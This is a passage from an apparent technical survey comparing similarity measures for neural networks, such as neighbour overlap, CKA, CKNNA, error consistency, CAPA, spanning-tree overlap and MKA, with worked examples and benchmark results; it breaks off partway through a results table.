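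Guan and colleagues tested SAC on stolen copies that the thief had altered, for example by further training. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a random stolen copy looks more like the original than a random unrelated model does. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the hardest setting for direct comparison, the thief retrained a ten-class model for ten different classes. Methods that check whether both models make the same mistake on specially altered images don't work here, because the retrained model no longer has the original labels. SAC had an AUC of 1.00 when it used probabilities.

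With predicted labels alone, the AUC was 0.9 if the thief had retrained only the last layer and 0.0 if they had retrained every layer. An AUC of 0.0 means that every unrelated model scored as more similar to the original than any copy did. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' shared origin that the labels lacked.

When the classes are the same, the advantage over labels is smaller. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, compared SAC with a simple baseline, which takes images that the original model misclassifies and checks how often the suspect gives the same wrong label. With 100 images per test and at most 5% false accusations, these are the shares of stolen copies that each method detected:

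| How the thief made the copy | SAC | Same wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Removed some of the original's weights | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Trained a new model on the original's probabilities | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Trained a new model on the original's labels | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Trained on its labels, with protection against misleading inputs | 1.00 | 0.92 |

SAC has a small lead in most rows and a larger one where the thief had only labels to learn from. For several easier kinds of theft, both methods detected every copy. SAC and another method that compares pairs of outputs got worse when the number of images rose from 100 to 400, while methods that compare the outputs directly levelled off. Godinot and colleagues suspect that with more images, the similarities within each model increase whether or not the models are related. Neighbour overlap doesn't use the size of the similarities, so this result may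 not apply to it.

### Logits, probabilities or last-layer features

Logits and probabilities can give an image different neighbours even after the constant is gone. Take three images with these logits for cat, dog and car:

| Image | Logits | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 2, 0 | 99.96% |
| Y | 10, 2, −8 | 99.97% |
| Z | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% |

X is nearer to Z than to Y by Euclidean distance between logits (6 against 8), and subtracting each image's average logit doesn't change the order. X is nearer to Y by distance between probabilities, which is less than 0.0001 to Y and 0.18 to Z. The large difference between X and Y in the car logit hardly affects the probabilities, because the model gives "car" almost no probability for either image. With 1,000 classes, distances between logits may depend mostly on the hundreds of classes to which the model gives almost no probability.

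The features of the last internal layer are a third option, but they are not outputs. A ResNet-18 for ten classes maps 512 features to ten logits, so at least 502 independent directions in the feature space have no effect on the logits. Two models can differ in these directions and still compute the same function.

The benchmark *ReSi* (2024), which tests whether similarity scores track differences in outputs, nevertheless uses this layer. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) explains that the layer's features feed directly into the final classification step, so they should be closely tied to the predictions. *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* (2024) provides a way to check how close the tie is in a given model. For pairs of ImageNet images, it correlates the similarity of their last-layer features with the difference between their predicted probability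 distributions, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. A strong negative correlation means that images with similar features also tend to get similar probabilities.

The options compare as follows:

| Vectors | Changes that leave the overlap the same | Changes without effect on the labels that can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer features | Any change to the final layer | Directions that the final layer discards |
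| Logits | Temperature | Constants, scores of ruled-out classes |
| Logits minus their average | Temperature, constants | Scores of ruled-out classes |
| Probabilities | Constants | Temperature, tiny differences in confidence |

Probabilities are the natural choice for measuring functional similarity when people use the classifier's confidence, provided that few outputs are close to 0 or 1. If many are, using logits minus their average avoids the resulting ties but gives weight to classes that hardly affect the result. Comparing last-layer features measures representational similarity, even though these features are only one step away from the output.

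### Direct measures

When both classifiers have the same classes, one can compare their outputs input by input. The simplest measure is the agreement rate,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_A(i)=\hat y_B(i)\right],$$

where $\hat y_A(i)$ is model A's label for input $i$, and the bracket counts 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. Its weakness is that accurate classifiers agree often simply because both are right.

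Error consistency, the score of Geirhos and colleagues, corrects for this. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, this share would be

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_A a_B + (1-a_A)(1-a_B),$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the accuracies. The score is

$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two independent models with 90% accuracy have an expected share of 0.82, and two with 50% accuracy have 0.50, so the same observed share indicates less similarity for the accurate pair. In the earlier table with five images, models A and B are both right on three and never both wrong, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.6. With 80% accuracy each, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68, which gives the score of −0.25.

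Goel and colleagues point out that error consistency treats two different wrong labels as agreement and ignores probabilities. Their own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), addresses both problems. They designed it for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. It replaces the observed share with

$$c_{\text{obs}}^{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c} p_A(i,c)\,p_B(i,c),$$

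where $p_A(i,c)$ is the probability that model A gives to option $c$ on question $i$. This is how often the models would agree if each picked its answers at random according to its own probabilities. If every question has $C$ options, the expected value is

$$c_{\text{exp}}^{p} = \bar p_A\,\bar p_B + \frac{(1-\bar p_A)(1-\bar p_B)}{C-1},$$

where $\bar p_A$ is the average probability that model A gives to the correct option. The final formula has the same form as for error consistency.

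The six-input example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a, b and c belong to class 0 and d, e and f to class 1, so both models label everything correctly. The last column replaces each of model B's probabilities p by 1 − p, which swaps its classes:

| Measure | A and B | A and B with B's classes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 1 | 0 |
| Average difference in class-1 probability | 0.14 | 0.66 |
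| Error consistency | undefined | 0 |
| CAPA | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the agreement rate and the average difference in probability reflect the swap. Error consistency is undefined for the original pair because neither model makes any errors, and it can't distinguish the swap from a loss of accuracy. Like error consistency, CAPA measures only the similarity that accuracy doesn't explain, so it is close to 0 in both columns.

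CAPA can be 0 for two identical models. If both always give 0.7 to the correct one of two options, the observed and expected agreement are both 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. A low CAPA therefore doesn't imply that the outputs differ. Reporting the average difference in probability as well would show whether they do.

Goel and colleagues want a measure of functional similarity to adjust for accuracy, distinguish between different mistakes and use probabilities. Neighbour overlap on probabilities doesn't adjust for accuracy, because two models that separate the classes well share more neighbours for that reason alone. The within-class shuffle can correct for this. Overlap responds to different mistakes, since a cat image that one model classifies as a dog and the other as a car has different neighbours in each model. Overlap uses the probabilities only to rank neighbours.

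None of these measures shows how a model reaches its outputs. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to use similar strategies.

### The choice of inputs

Any comparison of outputs also depends on where the inputs come from. In *Rashomon Alignment*, Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026) computed the agreement rate of the same pairs of models on held-out test data and on 1,000 artificial inputs per test. The artificial inputs were spread uniformly over the range of the training data, so every region counted equally whether or not real data occur there.

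They compared a fully grown decision tree with a heavily pruned one on each of 92 datasets. Decision trees classify an input by applying a series of simple checks to it. The trees' agreement rates on test data and on uniform inputs had a correlation of 0.745, but on several datasets the trees agreed on over 80% of the test data and under 30% of the uniform inputs. No dataset had a high agreement rate on uniform inputs and a low one on test data.

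Two models that agree on most of the input space can in principle disagree more often on real data, because the data may be concentrated in the small region where the models differ. In a constructed example by Santos and colleagues, a logistic regression and a decision tree agreed on 95% of the input space but differed by 12 percentage points in accuracy, so they must have disagreed on at least 12% of the test data.

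The results are weak evidence about the size of the gap for two good neural networks. The pruning was so severe that many of the pruned trees probably gave nearly every input the same label. Uniform sampling is also a questionable standard for images, since random pixels are just noise. Still, noise can be informative about a network. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes used only random inputs in their comparison, and all three measures, including the agreement rate, were right in more than 76% of cases.

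Inputs that a model gets wrong are especially revealing. Suppose the original model has accuracy $\alpha$, the suspect has accuracy $\alpha'$, and they disagree on a fraction $\delta$ of all inputs. Where the original is right, a disagreement means that the suspect is wrong, so these disagreements make up at most $1-\alpha'$ of all inputs. The rest must fall where the original is wrong. As Godinot and colleagues prove, the models therefore disagree on at least

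$$\frac{\delta-(1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha}$$

of the original's errors. With accuracies of 90% and 95% and disagreement on 10% of all inputs, this is at least half of the errors.

Guan and colleagues saw a similar effect with SAC. Its AUC for detecting copies trained on the original's labels was 0.88 on ordinary images and 1.00 on images that combined patches from different photographs, which are harder to classify. Most models give the same answer on easy images, which hides their differences. Neighbour overlap probably depends even more on the choice of inputs, because the evaluation set supplies both the inputs to compare and their possible neighbours.

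### From neighbours to true labels

Overlap has a firmer connection to function when neighbours are compared with the true labels. Doimo and colleagues computed the share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belong to its own class, at different layers of a network. In ResNet-152, this share was 0.10 at layer 142 and rose to 0.72 towards the output. At layer 151, some images had almost no neighbours from their own class while others had almost only such neighbours, so the classes don't come together evenly. The share rose late and sharply in all six architectures the researchers compared, and its value at the output varied between architectures in line with their accuracy.

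If more than half of an image's neighbours belong to its class, a majority vote among them gives the right label. The share is therefore a measure of how well a layer's neighbour sets would serve for classification. It also limits the overlap between two models. Let $s_A$ be the share for an image in model A and $s_B$ the share in model B. The two neighbour sets can have at most $k\min(s_A,s_B)$ members of the image's class in common, and at most $k\min(1-s_A,1-s_B)$ others. The overlap at that image is therefore at most

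$$1-|s_A-s_B|.$$

If 90% of an image's neighbours come from its class in one model and 40% in the other, the overlap can't exceed 0.5. If the overlap averages 0.8 over all images, the two models' average shares of same-class neighbours differ by at most 0.2. A high overlap between outputs therefore guarantees that both models separate the true classes about equally well, but not that they give those classes the same labels, because swapping "cat" and "dog" in one model's outputs doesn't change any share.

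## How neighbour overlap differs from CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the same vectors as neighbour overlap, but it compares the two models' similarities over all pairs of inputs, near or far. In the usual version, linear CKA, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their vectors. The literature calls each model's table of these similarities a kernel matrix. Centring subtracts from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds the average of the whole table. Subtracting the model's average vector from every vector beforehand has the same effect. If $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the centred tables of models A and B, the score is

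$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each table read as one long vector. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 only if all distances between inputs are the same in both classifiers, up to a common scale factor.

Suppose each model represents three photographs, of two cats and a car, by a single number. Model A gives them 1, 2 and 6, and model B gives them 0, 4 and 5. Subtracting the averages leaves −2, −1 and 3 in A, and −3, 1 and 2 in B, so the centred tables are

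$$\bar K=\begin{pmatrix}4&2&-6\\2&1&-3\\-6&-3&9\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar L=\begin{pmatrix}9&-3&-6\\-3&1&2\\-6&2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and summing the products gives 121. The squared entries in each table sum to 196, so CKA is 121/196, or about 0.62.

The diagonal contributes 73 of the 121. The pair made up of the first cat and the car, which are the farthest apart in both models, contributes 72, and the other two pairs contribute −24. Agreement about which inputs are unlike therefore raises CKA but does not affect neighbour overlap. At k = 1 the overlap is 2/3, because in both models the second cat is the nearest neighbour of the other two photographs, but its own nearest neighbour is the first cat in A and the car in B.

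CKA has no neighbourhood size to choose, so the class-1 probabilities in the six-input example give a single score, 0.82.

### From CKA to neighbour overlap

Huh and colleagues show that two changes turn CKA into neighbour overlap. The first is to keep only pairs that are near neighbours in both models. Let $\alpha(i,j)$ be 1 if input $j$ is among the k nearest to input $i$ in both models, and 0 otherwise. The restricted sum is

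$$S(K,L)=\sum_{i,j}\alpha(i,j)\,\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij},$$

and dividing it by $\sqrt{S(K,K)\,S(L,L)}$ gives CKNNA. In $S(K,K)$, both neighbour sets come from model A, so the sum covers all of A's neighbours.

The other change is to replace every product $\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}$ with 1. The restricted sum then counts the shared neighbours, so it equals $nk$ times the overlap, and each sum under the root becomes $nk$. Dividing gives the neighbour overlap.

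In the example with three photographs, the steps look like this:

| Score | Entries in the sum | Sum for A and B | Sum for each model with itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | All nine | 121 | 196 | 0.62 |
| CKNNA, k = 2 | All but the diagonal | 48 | 98 | 0.49 |
| CKNNA, k = 1 | Shared nearest neighbours | −12 | 17 | −0.71 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | The same, each counted as 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

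CKNNA is negative at k = 1 because a nearest neighbour in such a small set can still be less similar than average. In model B, the second cat is nearest to the first, but their centred similarity is −3. This should be rare in large sets, where near neighbours are usually much more similar than average. (Huh and colleagues subtract only the row averages, which changes these numbers but not the argument.)

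"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" defines CKNNA so that an input is not its own neighbour. With the largest possible k, CKNNA is therefore CKA without the diagonal, not the original CKA as the paper describes it. The difference matters because the diagonal is the main source of CKA's high chance level.

Huh and colleagues used CKNNA to find out at what neighbourhood size, k, vision and language models become more alike. They computed it on the internal features of both kinds of model for 1,024 captioned images, varying k from small values up to the whole set. With large k, the relationship between the score and the language model's performance was inconclusive. As k shrank, a consistent trend emerged of higher scores for better language models. They divided each curve by its standard deviation, so the curves show how consistent the trend is but not how large.

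Gröger and colleagues found that k mattered much less. The correlation between CKNNA and language-model capability fell only from 0.87 at k = 10 to 0.84 at k = 100. But before calibration, the correlation was clearly lower for debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal, than for ordinary CKA. Leaving out the diagonal may therefore explain part of the weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw at large k.

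Huh and colleagues prefer neighbour overlap to CKA for two reasons. Their early attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They also consider CKA too strict for their purpose, since the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The second reason is better, because choosing a score because it shows the expected trend makes that trend weaker evidence. The choice of score mattered less among their 78 vision models, where most of the scores they tried ranked pairs of models similarly.

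### All neighbours shared, low CKA

Model A places the three photographs at 1, 2 and 6, so the distances between them are 1, 4 and 5. Suppose model C places the same photographs at the corners of a right triangle, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2), where the distances are 1, 2 and √5. Each distance in C is the square root of the corresponding distance in A, so the distances keep their order. The neighbour overlap is therefore 1 at every k, while CKA is 0.98.

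A stronger stretch can lower CKA much further. Suppose that whenever two inputs are a distance $r$ apart in A, their similarity in C is $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$. Vectors with these similarities always exist, and their squared distances are

$$2\left(1-e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which grows with $r$. The order of all distances is therefore the same in both models. But if σ is very small, almost every distance in C is close to √2, and C treats all pairs nearly alike. CKA then approaches

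$$\sqrt{\frac{P}{n-1}},$$

where $P$ is A's participation ratio, its effective number of directions. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.03 if A varies in one direction and 0.44 if it varies equally in 200. It is also the score that a random shuffle would give, since shuffling the inputs of a model that treats all pairs alike changes nothing. CKA can thus be at its chance level while the overlap is 1. On a computer, rounding would eventually produce ties, but a moderate σ avoids them and still lowers CKA.

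Shi and colleagues prove that training can produce this stretch. They study an idealised form of contrastive learning, which trains a model to place matching inputs close together and others apart. Two common loss functions, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, produce different distances, related by the formula above, but the order of the distances is the same. In a simulation of this setting with about 17 billion training examples, 94 of 96 pairs of learners produced the same order for all distances among eight test inputs.

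Real networks did not behave this way. Shi and colleagues trained image networks with the two losses on 500,000 images, and all 64 pairs disagreed even on their neighbour sets. Fitting the best increasing curve from one model's squared distances to the other's removed a median of only 15% of the disagreement left by a straight-line fit. For the features of 136 pairs of existing vision and language models, the curve explained a median of at most about 0.1% of the total disagreement beyond what the straight line explained.

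Nonlinear stretching of the distances is therefore a poor explanation for real models' low CKA scores. However, a linear relationship between squared distances can include a constant added to all of them, which lowers CKA without changing their order. These tests do not show how much of the low CKA comes from such a constant.

### High CKA, few shared neighbours

The opposite case arises because CKA gives far more weight to the directions in which a model's vectors vary most. If $\lambda_p$ is the variance of A's vectors along its direction $p$ (times n), and $\mu_q$ is the same for B's direction $q$, the top of the CKA formula equals

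$$\sum_{p,q}\lambda_p\,\mu_q\,(u_p\cdot v_q)^2.$$

Here $u_p$ lists the inputs' positions along direction $p$ in A, scaled to length 1, and $v_q$ is the equivalent list for direction $q$ in B. A direction with ten times the spread of another has 100 times the variance. If both models share both directions, the wider direction contributes 10,000 times as much as the narrower one.

Suppose two models each represent 500 animals and 500 vehicles, using eleven numbers per item. In both models, the first number is −10 for animals and 10 for vehicles. The other ten numbers are random, with a standard deviation of 1, and unrelated between the models. CKA is about 0.999 because the first number varies much more than the others and so dominates the calculation.

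The neighbours, however, depend only on the ten random numbers. An animal is about 20 or more away from every vehicle but typically 4 or 5 away from another animal, so its nearest neighbours are all animals. Each model orders those animals differently, so the expected overlap at k = 10 is 10/499, or 0.02, compared with 0.01 by chance. The same can happen with the ten perfectly separated classes discussed earlier. If both models arrange the class centres alike, CKA approaches 1 as the classes get tighter, but the overlap at k = 10 stays at 0.10.

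Doimo and colleagues observed something similar within one classifier when they compared each layer of ResNet-152 with its output layer on 5,000 ImageNet images, 100 from each of 50 classes. Linear CKA rose steadily from the early layers onwards, while neighbour overlap again jumped only near the end. Their explanation is that the middle layers already separate broad groups such as animals and artefacts, which also shape the output, but an image's neighbours match those at the output only once the individual classes form.

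Other evidence suggests that a few strong features of the data can dominate CKA. In *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) cite earlier findings that removing directions with little variance hardly changes the similarity table, and that a few dominant inputs cause much of the similarity CKA measures between layers of a network. When they compared the layers of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, CKA showed large blocks of mutually similar layers, which faded when they restricted the table to nearest neighbours.

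For classifiers, the dominant directions are likely to be those that separate the classes, especially near the output. Two accurate classifiers may therefore have a high CKA mainly because both separate the classes and place similar classes near each other, even if they order the images within a class differently.

### CKA with a narrow kernel

CKA can use similarities other than the dot product, commonly the Gaussian kernel $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $r$ is the distance between two points. As σ grows, Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA, a result that Islam and colleagues credit to Alvarez. When σ is small, only very close pairs have a noticeable similarity, which suggests that the score should behave like neighbour overlap.

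Doimo and colleagues computed Gaussian CKA between the layers of ResNet-152 and its output. With the kernel width σ set to 0.2 times the average distance to the nearest neighbour, CKA followed nearly the same curve as neighbour overlap. The jump near the end of the network became sharper as they reduced σ.

Gröger and colleagues found the opposite. In their test with σ = 0.1, described earlier, most pairs of vision and language models scored no higher than chance on CKA, although their neighbour overlap was above chance.

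The kernels in the two studies were probably about equally narrow. If nearest neighbours were about 0.63 apart, as assumed earlier, then σ = 0.1 is about 0.16 times that distance. Even typical nearest neighbours in both studies would then have a similarity of almost zero, so only unusually close pairs would count.

A classifier packs images of the same class tightly together, so its output layer may contain many such pairs. Features of varied Wikipedia images may contain few. This difference would explain why the same kind of score worked in one study and not in the other, though neither study tested that explanation.

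A slightly wider kernel is a fairer test of whether models agree on local distances. With σ = 0.5, two inputs 0.63 apart have a similarity of 0.45, while two unit vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.02, so the kernel distinguishes near inputs from far ones. With this kernel, Gröger and colleagues found alignment above chance, although it stopped rising for the largest language models.

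### Spanning trees

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two respects at once. One covers near neighbours and the other covers all pairs, and one uses only the identity of the neighbours while the other uses the size of each similarity. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects that Gröger and colleagues changed both when they compared the two scores, so their results cannot show that convergence between models is local. It proposes four scores that vary one respect at a time:

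| | Which inputs are linked | Which are linked, and how far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Near neighbours | Neighbour overlap | Overlap weighted by agreement in distance |
| The whole set | Spanning-tree overlap | Tree overlap weighted by agreement in distance |

A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. To build it, a program goes through all pairs from closest to farthest and links two inputs if they are not already connected through others. Spanning-tree overlap is the fraction of the n − 1 links that two models' trees share.

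In the six-input example, the inputs lie on a line, so each tree links adjacent inputs. Model A's tree is a–b–c–d–e–f, and model B's is a–c–b–e–f–d. They share the links b–c and e–f, so the tree overlap is 2/5.

The paper applied the four scores to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using internal features for 1,024 captioned images at the best-matching layers. After calibration, both unweighted scores were above chance for every pair and generally rose with model size. They ranked the pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). The paper concludes from this that relations among inputs converge across the whole set, not only locally.

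The weighted scores multiply each shared link by the distance weight described earlier, in which a small τ punishes even slight mismatches. This is how much of the unweighted score remained on average:

| τ | Weight of a 10% mismatch | Neighbour overlap | Spanning-tree overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall is inevitable because a smaller τ lowers every weight unless the distances match exactly. As a rough estimate, if the mismatch in distances followed an exponential distribution on the log scale with a mean of 0.16 (a difference of about 17%), the shares for neighbour overlap would be 86%, 38% and 6%, which are close to the observed values. So when a vision model and a language model share a neighbour, they seem to place it at roughly, but not exactly, the same relative distance.

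As τ shrank, the weighted scores rose less with model size, both for near neighbours and for trees. This is the stronger evidence that distances converge less. The same happened with video and text models. At the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, a mismatch of only 0.1% reduces a link's weight to about 0.00005. The score then depends on a few near-exact matches and is noisy, so the flat trends at moderate settings are better evidence.

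### Are spanning trees global?

Shi and colleagues object that spanning-tree overlap mostly repeats neighbour overlap at k = 1. Every tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. The program reaches this link before any of the input's longer ones, while the input is still unconnected, so it always adds the link. Two inputs that are each other's nearest neighbours share a link, but these links still make up at least half the tree.

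The remaining links are bridges between groups. In the six-input example, model A's only bridge is c–d and model B's is b–e. Both links that the trees share are nearest-neighbour links.

For 136 pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up 87.5% of the shared links at the middle layers and 88.9% at the last layers. The close match between tree overlap and neighbour overlap is therefore weak evidence of convergence across the whole set.

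Nearest-neighbour links made up 84 to 85% of each tree, so the models shared bridges only somewhat less often than nearest-neighbour links. The number of shared bridges was above chance for 93% of the pairs at the middle layers and for all pairs at the last layers. Larger models have not been shown to share more bridges. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, the trend at the last layer was positive (0.57) but not significant.

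A minimum spanning tree joins even separate groups of inputs by the shortest available link, so it contains little information about the distances between inputs that are far apart. Those distances can dominate CKA. Both are global, but the tree only connects the whole set, whereas CKA compares all pairs.

### Ordering the criteria by strength

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the dispute comes from using criteria of different strength. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that meets it also meets the other. For exact agreement, and without ties, the main criteria form this order, in which each row implies the rows below it:

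| The models agree exactly on | Score that reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| All distances, up to a common scale | CKA |
| The order of all distances | Spanning-tree overlap |
| The order of the other inputs around each input | Triplet Similarity Index |
| The k inputs nearest to each input | Neighbour overlap at that k |

A score in the right-hand column can also reach 1 when two models lack the agreement listed in its row. In particular, two models can have the same tree but order some distances differently. Having the same tree also doesn't guarantee that they have the same neighbour sets, or vice versa.

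Two models can have the same tree but different nearest neighbours, even with only three inputs. Suppose a, b and c lie on a line in that order in both models, but b is nearer to a in one and nearer to c in the other. Both trees link a to b and b to c, so the tree overlap is 1. Only b's nearest neighbour differs, so the neighbour overlap at k = 1 is 2/3.

The reverse can also happen. Take two close pairs of inputs, a with b and c with d, and suppose that the distances a–c and b–d are shorter than a–d and b–c in both models. If a–c is the shortest of these four distances in one model and b–d is the shortest in the other, the link that joins the two pairs differs between the trees, and they share only two of three links. The order of each input's neighbours stays the same, because a–c and b–d have no input in common and are never compared in a ranking, so neighbour overlap is 1 at every k.

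The studies can disagree about the same models partly because some measure stronger kinds of similarity than others. Huh and colleagues claim that models converge towards a shared set of distances, which is the strongest kind, but their main evidence is neighbour overlap, one of the weakest. Two models can have the same neighbours but different distances, so this evidence is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it.

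Gröger and colleagues argue that global convergence implies local convergence, because matching all distances also preserves the neighbours. This is true when the distances match exactly, but it does not extend to scores below 1. In the example with animals and vehicles, CKA is 0.999 and the overlap is 0.02, so a CKA close to 1 guarantees very little about neighbours.

### Manifold-approximated kernel alignment

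Islam and colleagues propose manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), a measure intermediate between neighbour overlap and CKA. Its name refers to the idea that data with many dimensions often lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions, called a manifold. Straight-line distances approximate distances along this surface only between nearby points, so MKA uses only each input's k nearest neighbours. Unlike neighbour overlap, it gives closer neighbours more weight.

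The weights come from UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance from input $i$ to its neighbour $j$, and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour, the weight is

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

For each input, the nearest neighbour has a weight of 1 and all inputs outside the neighbour set have a weight of 0. The program chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each input so that its neighbours' weights add up to the same total $D$. An outlier therefore counts as much as an input in a dense region.

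MKA then compares the two models' weight tables as CKA does, but it subtracts only the row averages. Because every row has the same total, the score simplifies to

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} w^A_{ij}w^B_{ij}-D^2}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_{i,j} (w^A_{ij})^2-D^2\right)\left(\sum_{i,j} (w^B_{ij})^2-D^2\right)}}.$$

This formula makes the connection with neighbour overlap precise. If all k neighbours had a weight of 1, then $D$ would be k, and the score would be

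$$\frac{O_k-k/n}{1-k/n}.$$

This is the chance-corrected overlap, except that it uses n instead of n − 1. MKA is therefore close to a chance-corrected neighbour overlap that gives nearer neighbours more weight.

Islam and colleagues also tested a simpler version, kCKA, which is Gaussian CKA restricted to the k nearest neighbours, with one σ for the whole set. In one comparison, they moved two clusters of points farther apart without changing either cluster. Gaussian CKA between the original and altered sets fell as the gap grew. MKA settled at a high value, as expected, because the neighbours within each cluster stay the same. kCKA was more sensitive to the choice of k than MKA was.

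Some of the stretches that lower CKA also leave MKA unchanged. Multiplying all distances by a positive constant changes $\sigma_i$ but not the weights, and adding a constant changes neither, because the formula subtracts $\rho_i$. A curved stretch does change the weights, for example by altering how much farther away the tenth neighbour is than the second. MKA can then fall below 1 even though the neighbour overlap is still 1.

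## How well neighbour overlap does in tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true similarity of two neural networks, so researchers test similarity scores indirectly. One method is to train groups of models that differ in a known way, for example in their training labels, and check whether the score is higher within groups than between them. Another is to check whether pairs of models with lower scores also have outputs that differ more. All the tests below compute the score from internal features and use outputs only to check it.

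### Sensitivity and specificity

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity).

To test sensitivity, they took the features from the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted directions from them, starting with those along which the features vary least. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier on the remaining features to tell positive from negative sentences. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a change as detected once the altered features scored as less similar to the originals than the features of a network trained from another random seed did.

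| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds matching linear combinations of the two models' features. The Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after rotating one model's features to fit the other's as closely as possible.

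CKA missed most of the damage because it gives so much weight to the directions in which the representations vary most. CCA did best here but failed the specificity test. It rated layer 7 of one BERT as more similar to every other layer of the same network than to layer 7 of a BERT with another seed.

Ding and colleagues didn't test neighbour overlap, but the earlier example with 500 animals and 500 vehicles suggests how it would respond. Deleting the ten narrow directions leaves only the number that separates animals from vehicles. CKA between the original and altered features is still above 0.999. But all animals are now equally close to each other, so with random tie-breaking the overlap at k = 10 drops to 0.02. Which score is right depends on the task, because the deletion does no harm to a network that only has to tell animals from vehicles but ruins one that has to tell cats from dogs.

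Ding and colleagues then turned the idea into a general procedure. They collect many sets of features, pick the one with the highest accuracy as a reference, and compute how far each of the others is from it in accuracy and according to the measure. The rank correlation between these two distances shows how well the measure tracks differences in accuracy. They expect it to stay well below 1 even for a good measure, because networks differ in many ways and accuracy on one task reflects only some of them.

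### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* applies both kinds of test to 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Three of the measures use nearest neighbours, all with k = 10 and cosine similarity. They are the Jaccard similarity of the neighbour sets, rank similarity, and second-order cosine similarity, which takes all inputs in either model's neighbour set and compares their similarities to the original input in one model with those in the other. Jaccard similarity is closely related to neighbour overlap, which *ReSi* does not test.

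The image classifiers are three ResNets, two VGGs (an older convolutional design) and two vision transformers. The evaluation sets are 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-100, 50 images per class) and the 10,000 small test photographs of CIFAR-100 (100 per class). Each class has at least 50 images, so at k = 10 the scores depend heavily on how the models order images within a class.

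| Test | Models or layers compared | What a good score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ten models that differ only in random seed | Be lower for pairs with a larger accuracy gap |
| Outputs | The same ten models | Be lower for pairs with more different outputs |
| Random labels | Groups trained with 0%, 50% or 75% of labels randomised | Be higher within groups than between them |
| Shortcut | Groups trained on images with a coloured dot that matched the label at random, 75% of the time or always | The same |
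| Noise | Groups trained with different amounts of noise added to the images | The same |
| Layers | Different layers of one model | Fall as the layers get farther apart |

Each group has five models. The layer test uses intermediate layers, and all the others use the last layer before the output.

The accuracy, output and layer tests are scored by rank correlation, and a positive value means that the measure behaves as it should. For the three group tests, the benchmark ranks all pairs of models by similarity and computes the area under the precision–recall curve. The area is 1 if every pair from the same group ranks above every pair from different groups. With three groups of five models, 30 of the 105 pairs come from the same group, so a random ranking would score about 0.29.

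The table below gives the median result across the architectures, with ImageNet-100 before the slash and CIFAR-100 after it. The layer results are for ImageNet-100 only. "Table difference" is the size of the difference between the two models' tables of distances.

| Test | Jaccard, k = 10 | CKA | Procrustes | Table difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.04 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.23 | 0.06 / 0.14 | −0.04 / 0.08 |
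| Outputs (probabilities) | 0.32 / 0.48 | 0.04 / 0.47 | 0.19 / 0.64 | −0.22 / 0.24 |
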